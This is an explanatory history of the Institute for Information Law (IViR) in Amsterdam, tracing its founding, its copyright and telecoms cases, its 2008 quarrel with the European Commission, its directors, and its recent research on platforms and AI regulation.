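# The Institute for Information Law (IViR) in Amsterdam: history, leadership and funding

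## What information law is and how the institute was founded, 1984 to 1989

The Institute for Information Law (Instituut voor Informatierecht, or IViR) is a research institute in the law faculty of the University of Amsterdam. The university formally established it in 1989. IViR calls itself the oldest research institute in the faculty and one of the largest centres for information law in the world, though it gives no figures for its size. Its researchers began with copyright, media and telecommunications law and now also work on online platforms and AI.

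Information law is the law on producing, distributing, storing and using information, studied as one field. A practising lawyer would normally look for these rules under copyright, broadcasting, telecoms or data protection. The institute's founders thought these areas were merging and should be studied together.

The fullest account of how they came to that view is Egbert Dommering's *Nieuwe visies op intellectuele vrijheid, producten van de geest, en privacy* (2007), a chapter in a book about research at the university since 1970. Dommering directed the institute from 1989 to 2004, so this is an insider's history, and it ends with a plea for new funding. But for much of the founding he quotes the institute's annual report for 1988, which is much closer to the events.

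### Three phases, four questions

Dommering describes information as moving through phases. First, people produce it, for example as a scientific finding, a novel or an invention. They also produce information just by existing, since a face, a home address or a pattern of behaviour reveals something about them. Then the information travels, and others collect it. Some of it goes to a particular addressee, like a letter or a phone call, and some goes to anyone listening, like a broadcast. Networks also keep records of this traffic, which others can collect too. In the last phase, people store, order and use the information. A newspaper orders it in fixed sections, a library with a catalogue, and a search engine by answering each user's query. Dommering concedes that the scheme is simplified and that the phases overlap.

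The same four legal questions come up in every phase.

- Who owns it? One person's use of information leaves just as much for everyone else, and in electronic form it is often hard to keep non-payers out. Intellectual property law is a response to that problem. Copyright protects what Dommering calls the skin of information, meaning its form or expression, while a patent gives exclusive use of a technical invention for a limited time.
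- Who is free to share it or get at it? Freedom of expression includes access to sources, government documents among them. It collides with ownership when people argue over how long an exclusive right should last, or what a buyer may do with a copy.
- What about the people it describes? A celebrity may object to coverage of their private life. Companies and public authorities also take decisions about ordinary people on the basis of stored personal data.
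- What is the state's role? It can organise markets, for instance by dividing up radio frequencies. It can censor and eavesdrop. It can also pay for information it wants the public to have, as it does with public broadcasting.

These bodies of law developed separately. Dommering traces intellectual property and telecoms rules to the expansion of trade and industry in the later nineteenth century, free-speech rights to the American and French revolutions, and privacy law to urbanisation and the civil registers and uniform addresses that came with it. Lawyers therefore had good historical reasons for keeping the subjects separate, but the founders of IViR proposed to set that separation aside.

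### Why information and not the computer

In the early 1980s the computer was the fashionable subject. A new Dutch-Belgian journal, *Computerrecht*, opened in 1984 with an editorial on the unstoppable advance of "informaticarecht", roughly computer law. The editors described it as a melting pot of fields including contract law, intellectual property, criminal law, accounting and tax law.

The people who drafted IViR's research programme expected computer law to break up into the separate subjects it covered. Those subjects were linked only by the effect of electronic data processing, which was going to affect the whole legal order. A tax dispute about a computer system, for example, is still a tax dispute. Information seemed a more durable subject to the drafters because the law protects information itself, for its economic and intellectual value, and several legal doctrines already dealt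 with it.

Dommering concluded in 2007 that they had chosen well, because after twenty years computer law had indeed disappeared as a separate field and information law was finding followers abroad. He is hardly a neutral judge, and the chapter offers no evidence that computer law had disappeared. In Stockholm, a university institute for law and informatics that went back to a working party of 1968 was still running in the 2010s. The reasoning behind the choice is more convincing than his conclusion, since a field named after a machine is hard to keep distinct once the machine is everywhere. But "information" is also a very broad term, because nearly everything a lawyer handles is information in some sense. The four questions keep the field from expanding to cover the rest of the law.

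### The cable pirates

A case from the early 1980s illustrates this approach. Kabeltelevisie Amsterdam (KTA), the city's cable company, picked up television signals with a central dish and sent them by wire to 300,000 subscribers. When the regular broadcasters went off the air at the end of the evening, KTA switched to a test card. Pirates had placed a weak directional transmitter near the dish, where it was hard to trace, and aimed a narrow beam into it. Their signal replaced the test card with a film, followed by another, and Dommering recalls that in 1980 people in Amsterdam were coming to work yawning.

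When it looked as if pirated copies of newly premiered films would reach all of KTA's subscribers before the films had properly gone into circulation, the copyright holders took action. This led to the Dutch Supreme Court's "cable pirates" ruling of 14 January 1983, which held KTA liable under copyright law for distributing a film.

KTA had not picked the films. Its liability is probably explained partly by a parallel dispute over whether cable merely replaced the aerial on each subscriber's roof. In two rulings on the Amstelveen cable network, in 1981 and 1984, the Supreme Court held that it did not, because sending a programme over the cable was a new act of making the work public. On that view, the cable company is itself using the film, even if someone else sent it to the dish.

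The four questions fit the case, although Dommering does not apply them to it. The case belongs to the distribution phase, and ownership is the obvious issue. Freedom is also at issue, less obviously, because a company that must answer for everything on its wires has a reason to inspect the traffic and refuse some of it. The state is involved because a court had to decide which party in the chain should do the policing, in a country whose government still guarded its broadcasting system closely. Privacy hardly matters here, since nobody needed to know who was watching.

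For Dommering, KTA's liability announced the later argument about internet providers, and the resemblance is close. In 1995 the Church of Scientology moved to impound the servers of XS4ALL, a Dutch provider, because subscribers had posted a court document containing copyrighted Scientology texts. Hugenholtz (1995), in *Scientology Raises Question of Status Internet Service Providers*, asked whether a provider was a publisher, responsible for everything that passed through, or a telecom operator with the status of a common carrier. (Bernt Hugenholtz, a copyright scholar at IViR, later became its director.)

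This time the courts were more lenient towards the intermediary. In March 1996 the president of the District Court in The Hague ruled that providers only offer an opportunity to publish and in principle neither influence nor know what users supply. According to IRIS Merlin, a database of media-law reports, providers might bear responsibility if a publication was unmistakably wrongful and they could be assumed to know it. A second ruling followed in June 1999. According to Koelman and Hugenholtz (1999) in *Online Service Provider Liability for Copyright Infringement*, a study for the World Intellectual Property Organization, it held that the provider does not infringe copyright directly but may be liable if it fails to act after a warning.

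The Dutch justice minister, Korthals (1999), took a similar position that September in *Notitie over de aansprakelijkheid van tussenpersonen op het Internet*, writing that laying cables or running a network does not in itself make an intermediary liable under copyright law. This is hard to reconcile with the KTA ruling unless a cable company that relays programmes does more than provide the network, which is roughly what the Supreme Court had decided in the Amstelveen cases.

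Questions that were barely noticeable in 1983 became prominent online. In 2003 the appeal court in The Hague rejected all of Scientology's claims and put freedom of expression above copyright, as the digital-rights group EDRi reported in *Scientology loses legal battle with ISP's* (2003). Another case concerned privacy. Somebody had anonymously accused a stamp dealer named Pessers of fraud on a website, and Pessers wanted the accuser's name and address from Lycos, which hosted the site. Lycos refused, relying on the immunity that EU law had given providers in 2000, and lost in the Supreme Court in 2005. *Gezamenlijke noot onder HR 19 december 2003 (Buma/KaZaA)* (2009), a commentary on this and three other rulings, concluded that the promised immunity had turned out to be largely a sham.

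### From research programme to institute

The institute's founding began in 1984, when several of the faculty's departments, including constitutional law and intellectual property, joined in a conditionally funded research programme called "Informatierecht en uitingsvrijheid" (information law and freedom of expression). The 1988 annual report describes this as a logical step, since copyright scholars had widened their range to media and information law, where constitutional lawyers were also active.

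Meanwhile, a group outside the faculty had a similar idea. Under the name TeleCentrum Amsterdam, the city held talks with local businesses, Philips, KTA and the PTT, the state post and telephone company. The participants saw a need for an institute for information and communication. KTA had lost the pirate case, the kind of case such an institute would study, but Dommering does not link that loss to KTA's support for an institute, and the company may have had other reasons.

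Partly because of these talks, a foundation called the Stichting Informatie- en Communicatierecht was set up in 1986 to promote scholarship in information law. The law faculty decided to create the institute the same year. The Minister of Education and Science made the field a priority of national science policy and gave the institute "centre of excellence" status and start-up money. The university's executive board and the faculty also contributed. IBM's Dutch company supplied eight personal computers under a "joint study agreement". Dommering gives no sums and does not explain what IBM and the institute planned to study together.

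On 20 June 1989 the University Council decided to establish the institute under article 93 of the higher-education act of the time. The decision combined the 1984 programme and the 1986 initiative in one body.

Developments in law and policy during the 1980s favoured the institute. In 1987 the European Commission announced that it would open up the telecommunications market, and in 1988 the Netherlands made the first major revision of its telecoms law in a hundred years. Courts were working out whether copyright covered software. The Dutch constitution had included a right to privacy since 1983, and a law on personal records followed in 1989.

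Dommering contrasts the ministry's support for a group of researchers that was already forming with later ministers' preference for large top-down schemes, which he says too often got stuck in paperwork and bureaucracy. The contrast suits the chapter's closing call for a new impulse of the earlier kind, but the timing supports part of it, because the research programme was two years old when the minister's money came.

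### 1986, 1987 or 1989

IViR says on its website that it has been operational since 1986, but Dommering says the actual work started at the end of 1987. A 2013 notice on the Kluwer Copyright Blog about the institute's coming 25th birthday jokingly described the founding as "shrouded in myth and mystery" and counted the years from 1989.

The dates can be reconciled. By 1986 the faculty had decided to create the institute and a minister had approved, but "operational" probably overstates how far it had got. By 1988 it was certainly at work, although the university had not yet formally established it. It produced an annual report for that year and held a first meeting with a new association for media and communications law. The meeting was about a European Court of Justice ruling on foreign television. The Dutch government had allowed foreign programmes on cable only if they carried no Dutch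 subtitles, hoping to keep out advertising aimed at Dutch viewers, and the court found this discriminatory.

Accounts also differ on who took the decision in 1989. IViR credits the university's Executive Board on one page and its Board of Directors on another, which is probably the same body under a different English name. Dommering names the University Council. This version looks more reliable because it includes an exact date and an article of law, and because Dommering mentions the executive board separately as a source of start-up support. Both bodies may have been involved.

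### Three streams of money

Dutch universities sort their research money into three streams, and IViR's later finances are hard to follow without knowing what these are. The first stream is state money that a university passes on to its faculties and institutes. The second is competitive grants from academic funders, in which IViR includes the Dutch Research Council (NWO), the European Research Council (ERC) and the EU's Horizon Europe programme. The third is money for research that governments, EU institutions, NGOs, foundations or companies commission or support.

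The institute's early support fits these categories only loosely. The university's own contribution was first-stream money. The minister's start-up grant is also closest to the first stream, although it came on top of the normal budget. IBM's eight computers belong in the third stream.

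## Copyright, media and telecom research under Dommering and Hugenholtz, 1989 to the mid-2010s

Egbert Dommering directed IViR from 1989 until 2004. He held a part-time chair (0.4 fte) in information law and kept practising law throughout. His successor, Bernt Hugenholtz, had earned his doctorate in the institute's research programme in 1989 with a thesis on whether copyright protects factual data in the Netherlands, the United States and West Germany.

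The dates of Hugenholtz's term are less certain. Dommering called him the current director in 2007, and Hugenholtz signed a letter as director in August 2008. The law firm Brinkhof describes him as a former director in its profile *Bernt Hugenholtz* but gives no years. He probably took over in 2004, but no dated source confirms that year or the year he stepped down.

### Networks and services come apart

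On 4 July 1989, two weeks after its formal establishment, the institute began one of its first large projects, a study of long-term developments in technology and media for a ministerial committee on information policy. Dommering and Nico van Eijk worked on it for IViR, with Jens Arnbak, a professor in Delft, and Jan van Cuilenburg of the university's press institute. The results came out in 1990 as *Verbinding en ontvlechting in de communicatie*, roughly "connection and disentanglement in communication".

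At the time, each network served the purpose it was built for. The state telephone company controlled everything from the exchange to the handset, public broadcasting had its own wireless networks, and municipalities had cable networks for television. The researchers expected these vertically integrated arrangements to break up, with networks becoming more alike in what they could carry and services separating from the infrastructure. This would put existing forms of economic and political control under great pressure. For example, a cable company that carries phone calls does not fit neatly under either broadcasting or telephone rules.

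In 2007, Dommering judged that services and infrastructure had separated, as he had forecast, but that the merging of networks was still far from complete. Networks have merged much further since then, and calls and television now share a broadband line. He was assessing his own forecast, but the part about services and infrastructure is hard to dispute. That part was also easier to foresee, since the European Commission's 1987 plan for the telecoms market was already public.

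The internet made the question of control harder, because scientists had developed it outside the structure through which states managed telephony. IViR's researchers concentrated on domain names. Whoever controls the "root" of the naming system decides which new top-level domains exist, and therefore how scarce good names are. Registries gave names to whoever asked first, so speculators hoarded famous ones and trademark owners objected. Owners of big brands also preferred few top-level domains, while people used to allocating scarce resources wanted more. The compromise was ICANN, a private organisation in which public and private interests have to work together, though Dommering calls its legitimacy dubious.

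### Copyright without copies

In 1987, before IViR formally existed, Hugenholtz and Jaap Spoor published *Auteursrecht op software*, a book on copyright in software. They remarked in the introduction that in some circles it was still good form to understand nothing of technology, but that the average lawyer could no longer ignore computers.

In 1995 IViR organised a symposium for the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences on the future of copyright in a digital environment. According to the Kluwer Copyright Blog, this was the first international conference on copyright and the internet. John Perry Barlow, an early American internet campaigner, asked who in the audience ever used the internet, and Dommering recalls a few people hesitantly raising their hands. Barlow wanted to know how people could be paid for their intellectual work if anybody could copy it endlessly and send it around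 the world for free.

Copyright traditionally gives authors control over copying. This is awkward on a network, where sending a page from a server to a reader leaves copies along the way and another in the reader's own machine. If each copy needs permission, copyright begins to cover reading, which it never did with books. Hugenholtz argued that authors' exclusive rights should no longer rest only on "expanded notions of copying and reproduction". He wanted lawmakers to redefine these rights for networks.

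The EU's 2001 copyright directive later matched part of his proposal by giving authors a right over making their work available online. But it also defined reproduction broadly enough to include temporary copies, so an exception was needed to permit some of them.

Meanwhile, rights holders were trying to use technology to solve Barlow's problem. In the Imprimatur project, subsidised by the European Commission, IViR studied the legal conditions for digital rights management, which uses encryption and similar techniques to control who can use a file and on what terms. The institute published a book on the subject in 2000. Dommering concluded from this research that users would either take information from free, shared projects such as Wikipedia or sign individual contracts for it, and that traditional copyright would play no part in either case.

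That goes too far. Wikipedia and open-source software depend on licences, and their authors can set licence conditions because they hold the copyright. Dommering does concede that commerce and enforcement would still need copyright.

### Rules built into technology

Digital rights management is an example of what the American law professor Lawrence Lessig called "code", technology that regulates behaviour as a legal rule would. IViR held an international seminar on the subject in 2004, and Dommering and Lodewijk Asscher edited the resulting book, *Coding Regulation* (2006).

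Under ordinary law, a government that bans a website still has to catch the people who visit it, and they can defend themselves in court. If an internet provider filters the site out instead, users cannot reach it and may never learn that it exists.

In his 2007 history, Dommering explains why governments find this attractive. Newspapers and broadcasters have editors, whom the law can hold responsible. Online, the editor is often weak or missing, so the authorities turn to the companies the information has to pass through. They can order access providers to block sites and search engines to ignore certain terms, or press companies to install filters themselves under the name of self-regulation. Dommering compares this with France just before the Revolution. Malesherbes, who was in charge of policing books, wanted foreign books to come in through a few designated places, along routes officials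 could watch. The Chinese government controlled the gateways to its internet in much the same way.

Self-regulation is probably the hardest of these for a lawyer to deal with. The Dutch constitution forbids censorship outright, but that ban was a response to state control of the press, and a company that filters "voluntarily" is not the state. But Dommering noted that the debate then concerned only child pornography and terrorism, so the comparison with China looks strained for the Netherlands of 2007. He describes the seminar's subject but not the participants' conclusions, so they may not have shared his view.

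Governments were also becoming more interested in whom people contacted, when and from where, and less in what they said. Dutch and international authorities had attended an IViR workshop on such traffic data in 2002. In 2005 Van Eijk devoted his inaugural lecture as professor to the legal position of search engines.

### The quarrel with the European Commission

Much of Hugenholtz's work concerned European copyright. He helped found the Wittem Group, whose members drafted a European Copyright Code as a model for legislation, and the European Copyright Society, whose scholars comment on EU copyright policy. He also advised the European Commission, but publicly fell out with it in 2008.

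In December 2005 the Commission's internal-market department ordered two studies from IViR, which wrote them with researchers from other European institutes. One, finished in 2007, examined how member states had applied the 2001 directive. The other was *The Recasting of Copyright & Related Rights for the Knowledge Economy* (2006). The Commission had set several of its topics in advance, including whether to lengthen the protection of sound recordings. Performers and record companies have rights in a recording that are separate from the copyright in the song and at the time lasted 50 years.

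IViR's team rejected the main arguments for a longer term of protection and saw no compelling reason to harmonise the term for songs with several authors. They thought an EU-wide solution could help with orphan works, whose owners cannot be traced. They concluded that fifteen years of harmonisation had produced "mixed results at great expense" (quoted in EDRi's *Copyright extension term rejected by EU commissioned report*) and that its benefits for the internal market were largely unproven. The team advised the EU to show restraint at least until it had a coherent vision of what copyright was for.

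On 16 July 2008 the Commission nevertheless proposed to extend the term for recordings from 50 to 95 years. In its *Proposal for a European Parliament and Council Directive amending Directive 2006/116/EC* (2008), it argued mainly that session musicians would otherwise lose income as they grew old. These musicians work for record companies for a flat fee, but also receive a share of what broadcasters and discotheques pay to play recordings. Those who had played in the late 1950s and 1960s would soon stop receiving that share. The Commission estimated that around 7,000 performers in each large member state would lose income over the next ten years. Under its plan, record companies would set aside at least 20% of the extra revenue for session musicians. The companies, whose CD sales were falling, would also have more to spend on new talent.

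The Commission also wanted a single rule for co-written songs. One of its examples was "When Irish Eyes Are Smiling", whose composer died in 1927 and whose last surviving lyricist died in 1973. Some countries treated the song as one work and would protect all of it until 2043, while in others the music had been out of copyright since 1997.

On the use of expertise, the Commission wrote: "There was no need for external expertise."

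Hugenholtz replied on 18 August with IViR's *Open Letter concerning European Commission's 'Intellectual Property Package'* (2008), addressed to the Commission's president, José Manuel Barroso. He called the sentence about expertise "patently untrue", because the Commission's own tender had asked IViR to examine both the longer term and co-written songs. He wrote that the Commission had cited studies and data from interested parties but mentioned IViR's study only once, out of context, in a footnote to its impact assessment. He expected the Commission to acknowledge the work it had ordered, especially where it chose a different policy, though not to follow every academic recommendation. He added that the Commission seemed to intend to mislead the Council and the Parliament.

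The tender supports Hugenholtz on the first point. Deliberate deception is harder to show, since the Commission had published both studies on its website. A blogger at the IPKat, an intellectual property site, sided with him in *Truth, transparency and the role of academic research* (2008), despite wanting strong copyright for his own work. One reader objected that many academic experts push an ideological line too. That may be true, but the Commission could have explained why it disagreed with the study whether or not the study was right.

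In October a Dutch member of the European Parliament raised the matter as a breach of procedure. The Commission's guidelines required impact assessments to report any outside expertise and how the Commission had taken it into account. Doorn (2008), in *Gang van zaken bij impact assessment behorende bij voorstel 2008/464*, asked whether the Commission accepted that it had broken this rule.

Barroso does not seem to have answered the letter publicly. The nearest thing to a reply is the European Commission's *Commission services non-paper on a Joint Academic Statement* (2008), which officials sent to a Council working party that October. It responded to *Creativity stifled?* (2008), a joint statement by 50 European academics opposing the longer term, but this time the officials cited IViR's study repeatedly. They used it, for instance, to argue that record companies were best placed to digitise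 old recordings. They also criticised it for offering no empirical evidence on retail prices and for using trade figures based on where CDs were manufactured, which made Singapore the world's fifth-largest exporter of music. Their point about Singapore is a good one, but they did not mention that IViR had opposed the extension.

The officials also borrowed IViR's finding that broadcasters usually paid performers' organisations a lump sum, regardless of how many of the recordings were still protected. They cited it to show that a longer term would not cost broadcasters more, but it weakens their case because it also means that performers as a group would get no more from broadcasters. The officials admitted this, writing that more performers would each receive slightly less, for longer, and defended it on the moral ground that performers deserve an income for life.

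In 2011 the EU set the term of protection for sound recordings at 70 years and adopted a common rule for the copyright term of co-written songs. IViR had advised against both. It had seen a use for EU action on orphan works, and the EU adopted a directive on them in 2012.

### Staff, doctorates and an outside assessment

According to Dommering, the permanent staff stayed at around five to six full-time equivalents from the founding until 2007. All growth came from grants and commissioned research, which brought the average number of people working at IViR to about twenty.

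He counted thirty doctorates in the research programme between 1989 and 2007, though the list in his chapter has only 28 names. Their subjects roughly follow the institute's history. Several early theses deal with cable television, foreign broadcasters and the press, and later ones with technical protection of copyright works and anonymous communication. Hugenholtz, Van Eijk and Mireille van Eechoud, who led IViR's research by 2009, had all taken their doctorates in the programme.

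Kluwer's Information Law Series, a line of academic books, began with a congress in Amsterdam in 1991, where IViR presented its research programme to an international audience. Dommering showed Mondrian's *Broadway Boogie Woogie* next to a picture of a computer chip and suggested that people would now see the painting as a forecast of the information society. The series has since reached 48 volumes. Hugenholtz edited it with Dommering at first and then alone from 2000 to 2023. IViR added a master's in information law in 2005, partly to train future researchers.

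The best outside check on this record is *Kwaliteit & Diversiteit* (2009), by the Evaluatiecommissie Rechtswetenschappelijk Onderzoek. This committee, mostly professors and judges, assessed research from 2003 to 2008 at all nine Dutch law faculties. It put IViR's research staff at about 12 full-time equivalents in 2006 to 2008, including support staff. Only about three of these were permanent academics, fewer than the five to six that Dommering gives, probably because the committee counted time spent on research but not on teaching.

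The committee gave IViR 4.5 out of 5. Of the six Amsterdam programmes it rated, only European contract law scored higher, and the international law centre received the same score. Legal research had no citation index, so the scores depended heavily on the committee members' opinions of the publications they read.

They considered IViR's focus on information, regardless of technology, original and unique in the Netherlands and abroad. They also praised its international network and a commentary of more than 1,300 pages on European media law that Dommering co-wrote, which they called a labour worthy of monks. But they found the programme insufficiently coherent. Its seven research topics seemed to have no common question, four of the eight key publications were about copyright, and there was little on a general theory of information law. Privacy had received less attention after leading researchers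 left. These criticisms are awkward for an institute founded on the idea that these subjects belong together, and they suggest that the shared framework influenced daily research less than Dommering's history implies.

The committee also thought IViR had completed few doctorates, with four in three years, given that seven to ten were in progress. Dommering had called the institute's output exceptionally high, but he was comparing it with the small permanent staff, so the two judgements are compatible.

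Figures for the following years are scarcer. An undated profile, *Institute for Information Law*, written after July 2014, mentions over 25 researchers, but it is weak evidence because it appears on an anonymously hosted site.

IViR celebrated its 25th anniversary with an international conference, Information Influx, from 2 to 4 July 2014. According to IViR's *Publication list 2014* (2014), Hugenholtz and Christina Angelopoulos organised a panel on internet providers and the filtering of copyright infringements, a later form of the cable pirates problem. Another panel discussed legalising file-sharing. Some IViR researchers were already working on newer subjects that year, including pirate libraries of scientific books and how American intelligence services could get round the constitution by collecting internet traffic abroad.

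## The turn to platforms and AI, and how the institute is run in 2026

Nico van Eijk became director of IViR in 2014, so Hugenholtz must have stepped down by then. Van Eijk had arrived in 1987 as a doctoral candidate and wrote his thesis on broadcasting freedom and state interference. IViR's *Nico van Eijk benoemd tot voorzitter commissie van toezicht op de inlichtingen* lists him as co-director from 2004, which suggests he and Hugenholtz ran the institute together for ten years.

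He left to chair the CTIVD, the Dutch committee that oversees the intelligence and security services. The royal decree appointing him, Staatscourant's *Besluit van 1 oktober 2019 nr. 2019002047* (2019), took effect on 1 November 2019. In 2015, he had co-written a report proposing ten standards for the oversight of such services, according to IViR's *Publication list 2015*.

His successor is Martin Senftleben, a copyright and trademark scholar. The university appointed him to a chair on 29 October 2019, three days before Van Eijk's departure, and he started on 1 February 2020. The announcement by IViR (2019) covers only the chair, so it is unclear when he became director and who ran the institute that winter. The University of Amsterdam still described him as director in November 2026. Senftleben had worked at IViR as a young researcher and later litigated cases on hyperlinks and website blocking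 for the law firm Bird & Bird. Like Hugenholtz and Van Eijk, he took his doctorate in Amsterdam.

The co-director, Joost Poort, is an economist, not a lawyer. According to his IViR profile, *Dr. J.P. Poort*, he was a physicist before he became an economist, and he headed the competition and regulation group at SEO Economic Research, an Amsterdam research firm. His Amsterdam doctorate, from February 2015, was on empirical evidence for policy on telecoms, copyright and broadcasting. The profile does not include the date he became co-director.

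### Search engines, news and blockchains

Van Eijk's inaugural lecture on 17 June 2005 was titled, in translation, "Search engines: seek and ye shall find?". Search engines were an awkward subject for a media lawyer because they published little of their own and ran no public network, yet influenced what people read. Joris van Hoboken joined IViR in 2006 and completed his doctoral thesis on search engines and freedom of expression in 2012.

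Natali Helberger then took up a similar question about news in her ERC project, Personalised News, which examined news that a website or app selects for each reader using data about that reader. Only the reader sees a personalised selection, whereas anyone can buy a copy of a printed newspaper. Balázs Bodó, an economist and media scholar who had joined IViR in January 2013, therefore built systems through which people could donate their data to the project, according to IViR.

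The project's start date is uncertain, but Helberger was working on the subject by 2015. That April she gave a conference paper on profiling and newsreaders. In October she and colleagues, including Bodó, presented another on whether people should worry about "filter bubbles", in which personalisation shields them from unfamiliar views.

Bodó later won an ERC grant of his own and used it to found the Blockchain and Society Policy Research Lab. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep jointly, so nobody has to trust a single operator with it. Courts may therefore find no company to hold liable, whereas in the cable pirates case the Supreme Court could hold KTA liable because it stood between the pirates and the viewers.

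By the time of IViR's research programme for 2018 to 2023, *Rethinking the Rules for an Information Society in Flux*, these topics had moved to the centre of its work. The University of Amsterdam names five developments that call for attention and refers to the programme for details:

- personalised political, social and commercial information
- the changing role of intermediaries and gatekeepers
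- automated decision-making
- global trade in data and information services
- blockchain technology

IViR's *About us* still referred readers to this programme in 2026, three years after it had ended.

### Automated decisions and the Digital Services Act

In 2019 the law faculty began a research initiative on the digital transformation of decision-making, as part of a national plan for legal research. Van Hoboken, Helberger and Mireille van Eechoud, all from IViR, have led it. It covers systems that may replace human decision-makers in areas including the courts, the media, health care and employment. The University of Amsterdam's *Project description* asks what this shift means for public values. It also warns that the shift gives power to whoever collects the data and builds the models, which makes public bodies and others dependent on technology companies.

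A larger programme, Public Values in the Algorithmic Society (AlgoSoc), covers similar ground. The government awarded its funding in May 2022, according to TU Delft's *Dutch cabinet is awarding 21.3 million euros to the research project* (2022). Helberger leads it with Claes de Vreese, a communication scientist at the University of Amsterdam. Researchers at universities in Delft, Utrecht, Rotterdam and Tilburg also take part. The official kick-off was on 29 November 2023. IViR's *Public Values in the Algorithmic Society (AlgoSoc)* presents it as one of the institute's projects, but its lawyers work alongside computer scientists and researchers from other fields.

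The DSA Observatory is closer to traditional legal research. Van Hoboken founded it to follow the Digital Services Act. It is unlikely to be much older than the European Commission's December 2020 proposal for the act, and it existed by March 2024. Under the act, the largest platforms must assess the risks their services pose to society, including to fundamental rights. Simone Casiraghi, a postdoctoral researcher supervised by Van Hoboken, is studying these assessments.

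This work on automated decisions stretches the founders' idea of information law more than the work on platforms does. Platforms distribute information, much as cable companies did, but a system that rejects a job applicant uses information to make a decision that matters more to the applicant than the information itself. Dommering's scheme has room for this because he included decisions about ordinary people based on stored data. In his history, such decisions were one example under privacy, but they have since become the subject of IViR's largest joint programme.

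### The reports of 2015 and of 2025–2026

IViR's reports are a useful check on how much has changed because they are finished work, not just plans. The 2015 publication list has 21 books and reports. IViR's *Report*, a running list on its website, has 19 reports between June 2025 and November 2026, counting the Dutch and English versions of one study as one. The table gives examples from both lists.

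| Field | 2015 | June 2025 to November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright | Pay for authors and performers; exceptions for museums | Pay in the streaming economy; a registry for the public domain |
| Media and free speech | The future of European audiovisual rules; defamation | Media regulators and platforms; election disinformation |
| Telecoms and infrastructure | The value of mobile-phone frequencies | Public alternatives to existing mobile software |
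| Privacy and surveillance | Oversight of intelligence services; behavioural targeting | None by title |
| Platforms | A framework for choosing platform policy | A minimum age for social media; app stores |
| AI | None by title | Generative AI and democracy; the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act |
| Quantum technology | None by title | Effects on public values and fundamental rights |

Copyright made up about a third of the 2015 list and about a quarter of the recent one. The number of titles on AI rose from none to four, and the number on platforms from one or two to about six. Three of the platform titles concern election disinformation on Wikipedia and other sites that their users govern. The proportions are rough because the numbers are small and the 2015 list includes some books, while the later one has only reports.

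IViR has also continued its older kinds of work. In December 2025 it published a report on how a change in advertising on Dutch public broadcasting would affect the advertising market. The recent titles don't mention privacy, which probably exaggerates a real change, because studies of app stores or social media are likely to deal with personal data too. Similarly, the lack of AI titles in 2015 hides some early work on profiling and big data, which appeared as conference papers.

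### Arguments about AI

EU copyright law allows anyone with lawful access to a work to copy it for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. The owner can opt out, except when the copying is for scientific research. AI developers rely on this rule to train models on other people's work. João Quintais, a senior researcher at IViR, has examined the problems with the rule. Developers may train their models outside the EU, and they can invoke trade secrets when owners ask what material they used. According to IViR's summary, he suggests that voluntary codes of practice and careful contracts could help bring AI development into line with copyright.

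The proposal is modest, and its weakness is that developers can decline to sign a voluntary code. An opt-out also does little for authors who cannot find out whether a developer respected it. Secrecy may therefore be the more important problem, and IViR began a separate project on transparency and confidentiality in EU digital law in January 2026.

Quintais also leads a project on the moderation of generative AI content, which runs from April 2026 to March 2031. He and Marie-Therese Sekwenz, a postdoctoral researcher, are studying how EU law can deal with such content without damaging freedom of expression. As in the KTA case, liability could push a company to block too much. But an AI company would find it harder to argue that it only passes on other people's material, because its model produces the text or image.

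*LLMs as media technology* (2025), an article in IViR's publication list, proposes treating large language models, the systems behind chatbots, as media technology under Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects freedom of expression. It presents this both as a description of the models and as a view of how the law should treat them. The description is easier to accept, since people now get news and explanations from chatbots. But media law gives publishers both freedoms and responsibilities, and a chatbot has no editor in the usual sense, so the legal consequences are harder to settle. Hugenholtz raised a similar problem in 1995 when he asked whether an internet provider was a publisher or a carrier.

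*Transforming Copyright Exceptions Into User Rights* also deals with copyright and freedom of expression. Copyright has exceptions for uses such as quotation, but according to this work, the EU's Court of Justice weighs fundamental rights only within the limits of copyright legislation. A user must therefore meet the detailed conditions of an exception and an open-ended test that applies to all exceptions. The work proposes checking for competing fundamental rights at the start, so that unjustified infringement claims fail early. This could matter a great deal on platforms, where a claim can lead to the removal of content long before a court hears the case.

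IViR's researchers also write conventional commentary on the EU AI Act. For a 2025 handbook, Plixavra Vogiatzoglou and Laura Drechsler covered the articles on market surveillance and on the powers of authorities that protect fundamental rights.

The institute's criticism of the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act is less conventional. The European Commission wants the act to strengthen Europe's cloud and AI industries and make them less dependent on foreign providers. IViR's researchers responded to a consultation on the plan in July 2025 and published two papers about the proposal in November 2026. One is titled "Not the Industrial Policy the EU Needs". According to IViR's summary, the researchers think the proposal is not ambitious enough to make Europe more independent. They also object to the rapid expansion of data centres and to how little attention the proposal pays to sustainability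 and social effects.

These objections are in tension, since a more independent European cloud would presumably need more European data centres. They also take IViR some way from its original field. The environmental effects of data centres have little to do with who may own, share or see information. The organisation of markets is closer to that field, because Dommering's fourth question, about the role of the state, covers it, and telecoms law always had an element of industrial policy.

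The University of Amsterdam describes information law as technologically neutral, which implies that a new technology does not create a new subject. This is largely convincing for platforms and generative AI, where the same disputes over control and responsibility recur, sometimes with the same researchers involved. It is less convincing for industrial policy and automated decisions.

IViR's methods have probably changed more than its subjects. The institute worked with researchers from other fields as early as 1989, but it now has an economist as co-director, and some of its projects collect data from news readers or involve computer scientists. Bodó's chair is explicitly meant to cover more than legal doctrine, including how companies avoid or resist new rules.

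### Board, chairs and staff

IViR is part of the Amsterdam Law School and has its own managing board. In July 2026 IViR's *Staff* listed seven board members: Senftleben, Poort, Helberger, Van Hoboken, Bodó, Els De Busser and Anja Dobbelsteen. De Busser directs the master's in information law. Dobbelsteen left around the beginning of September, when Carla Lampers joined the institute. IViR does not say whether Lampers took Dobbelsteen's board seat.

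Two board members hold fairly new chairs. One is Van Hoboken, who became full professor of law and digital infrastructure on 1 March 2024 and joined the board at the same time. His chair covers telecoms, cloud computing and platforms, and he also leads a group on the law of quantum technologies. He has a degree in mathematics as well as law, and from 2007 to 2017 he sat on the board of Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital-rights organisation.

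Bodó has held his chair in information law and policy, with an emphasis on technology governance, since 1 January 2025. He argues that research on governing technology is too divided, both between academic disciplines and between technologies such as AI and platforms. In the 1980s, IViR's founders made much the same complaint about legal fields. Bodó also directs the law school's advanced master's in technology governance, which was new when he took up the chair.

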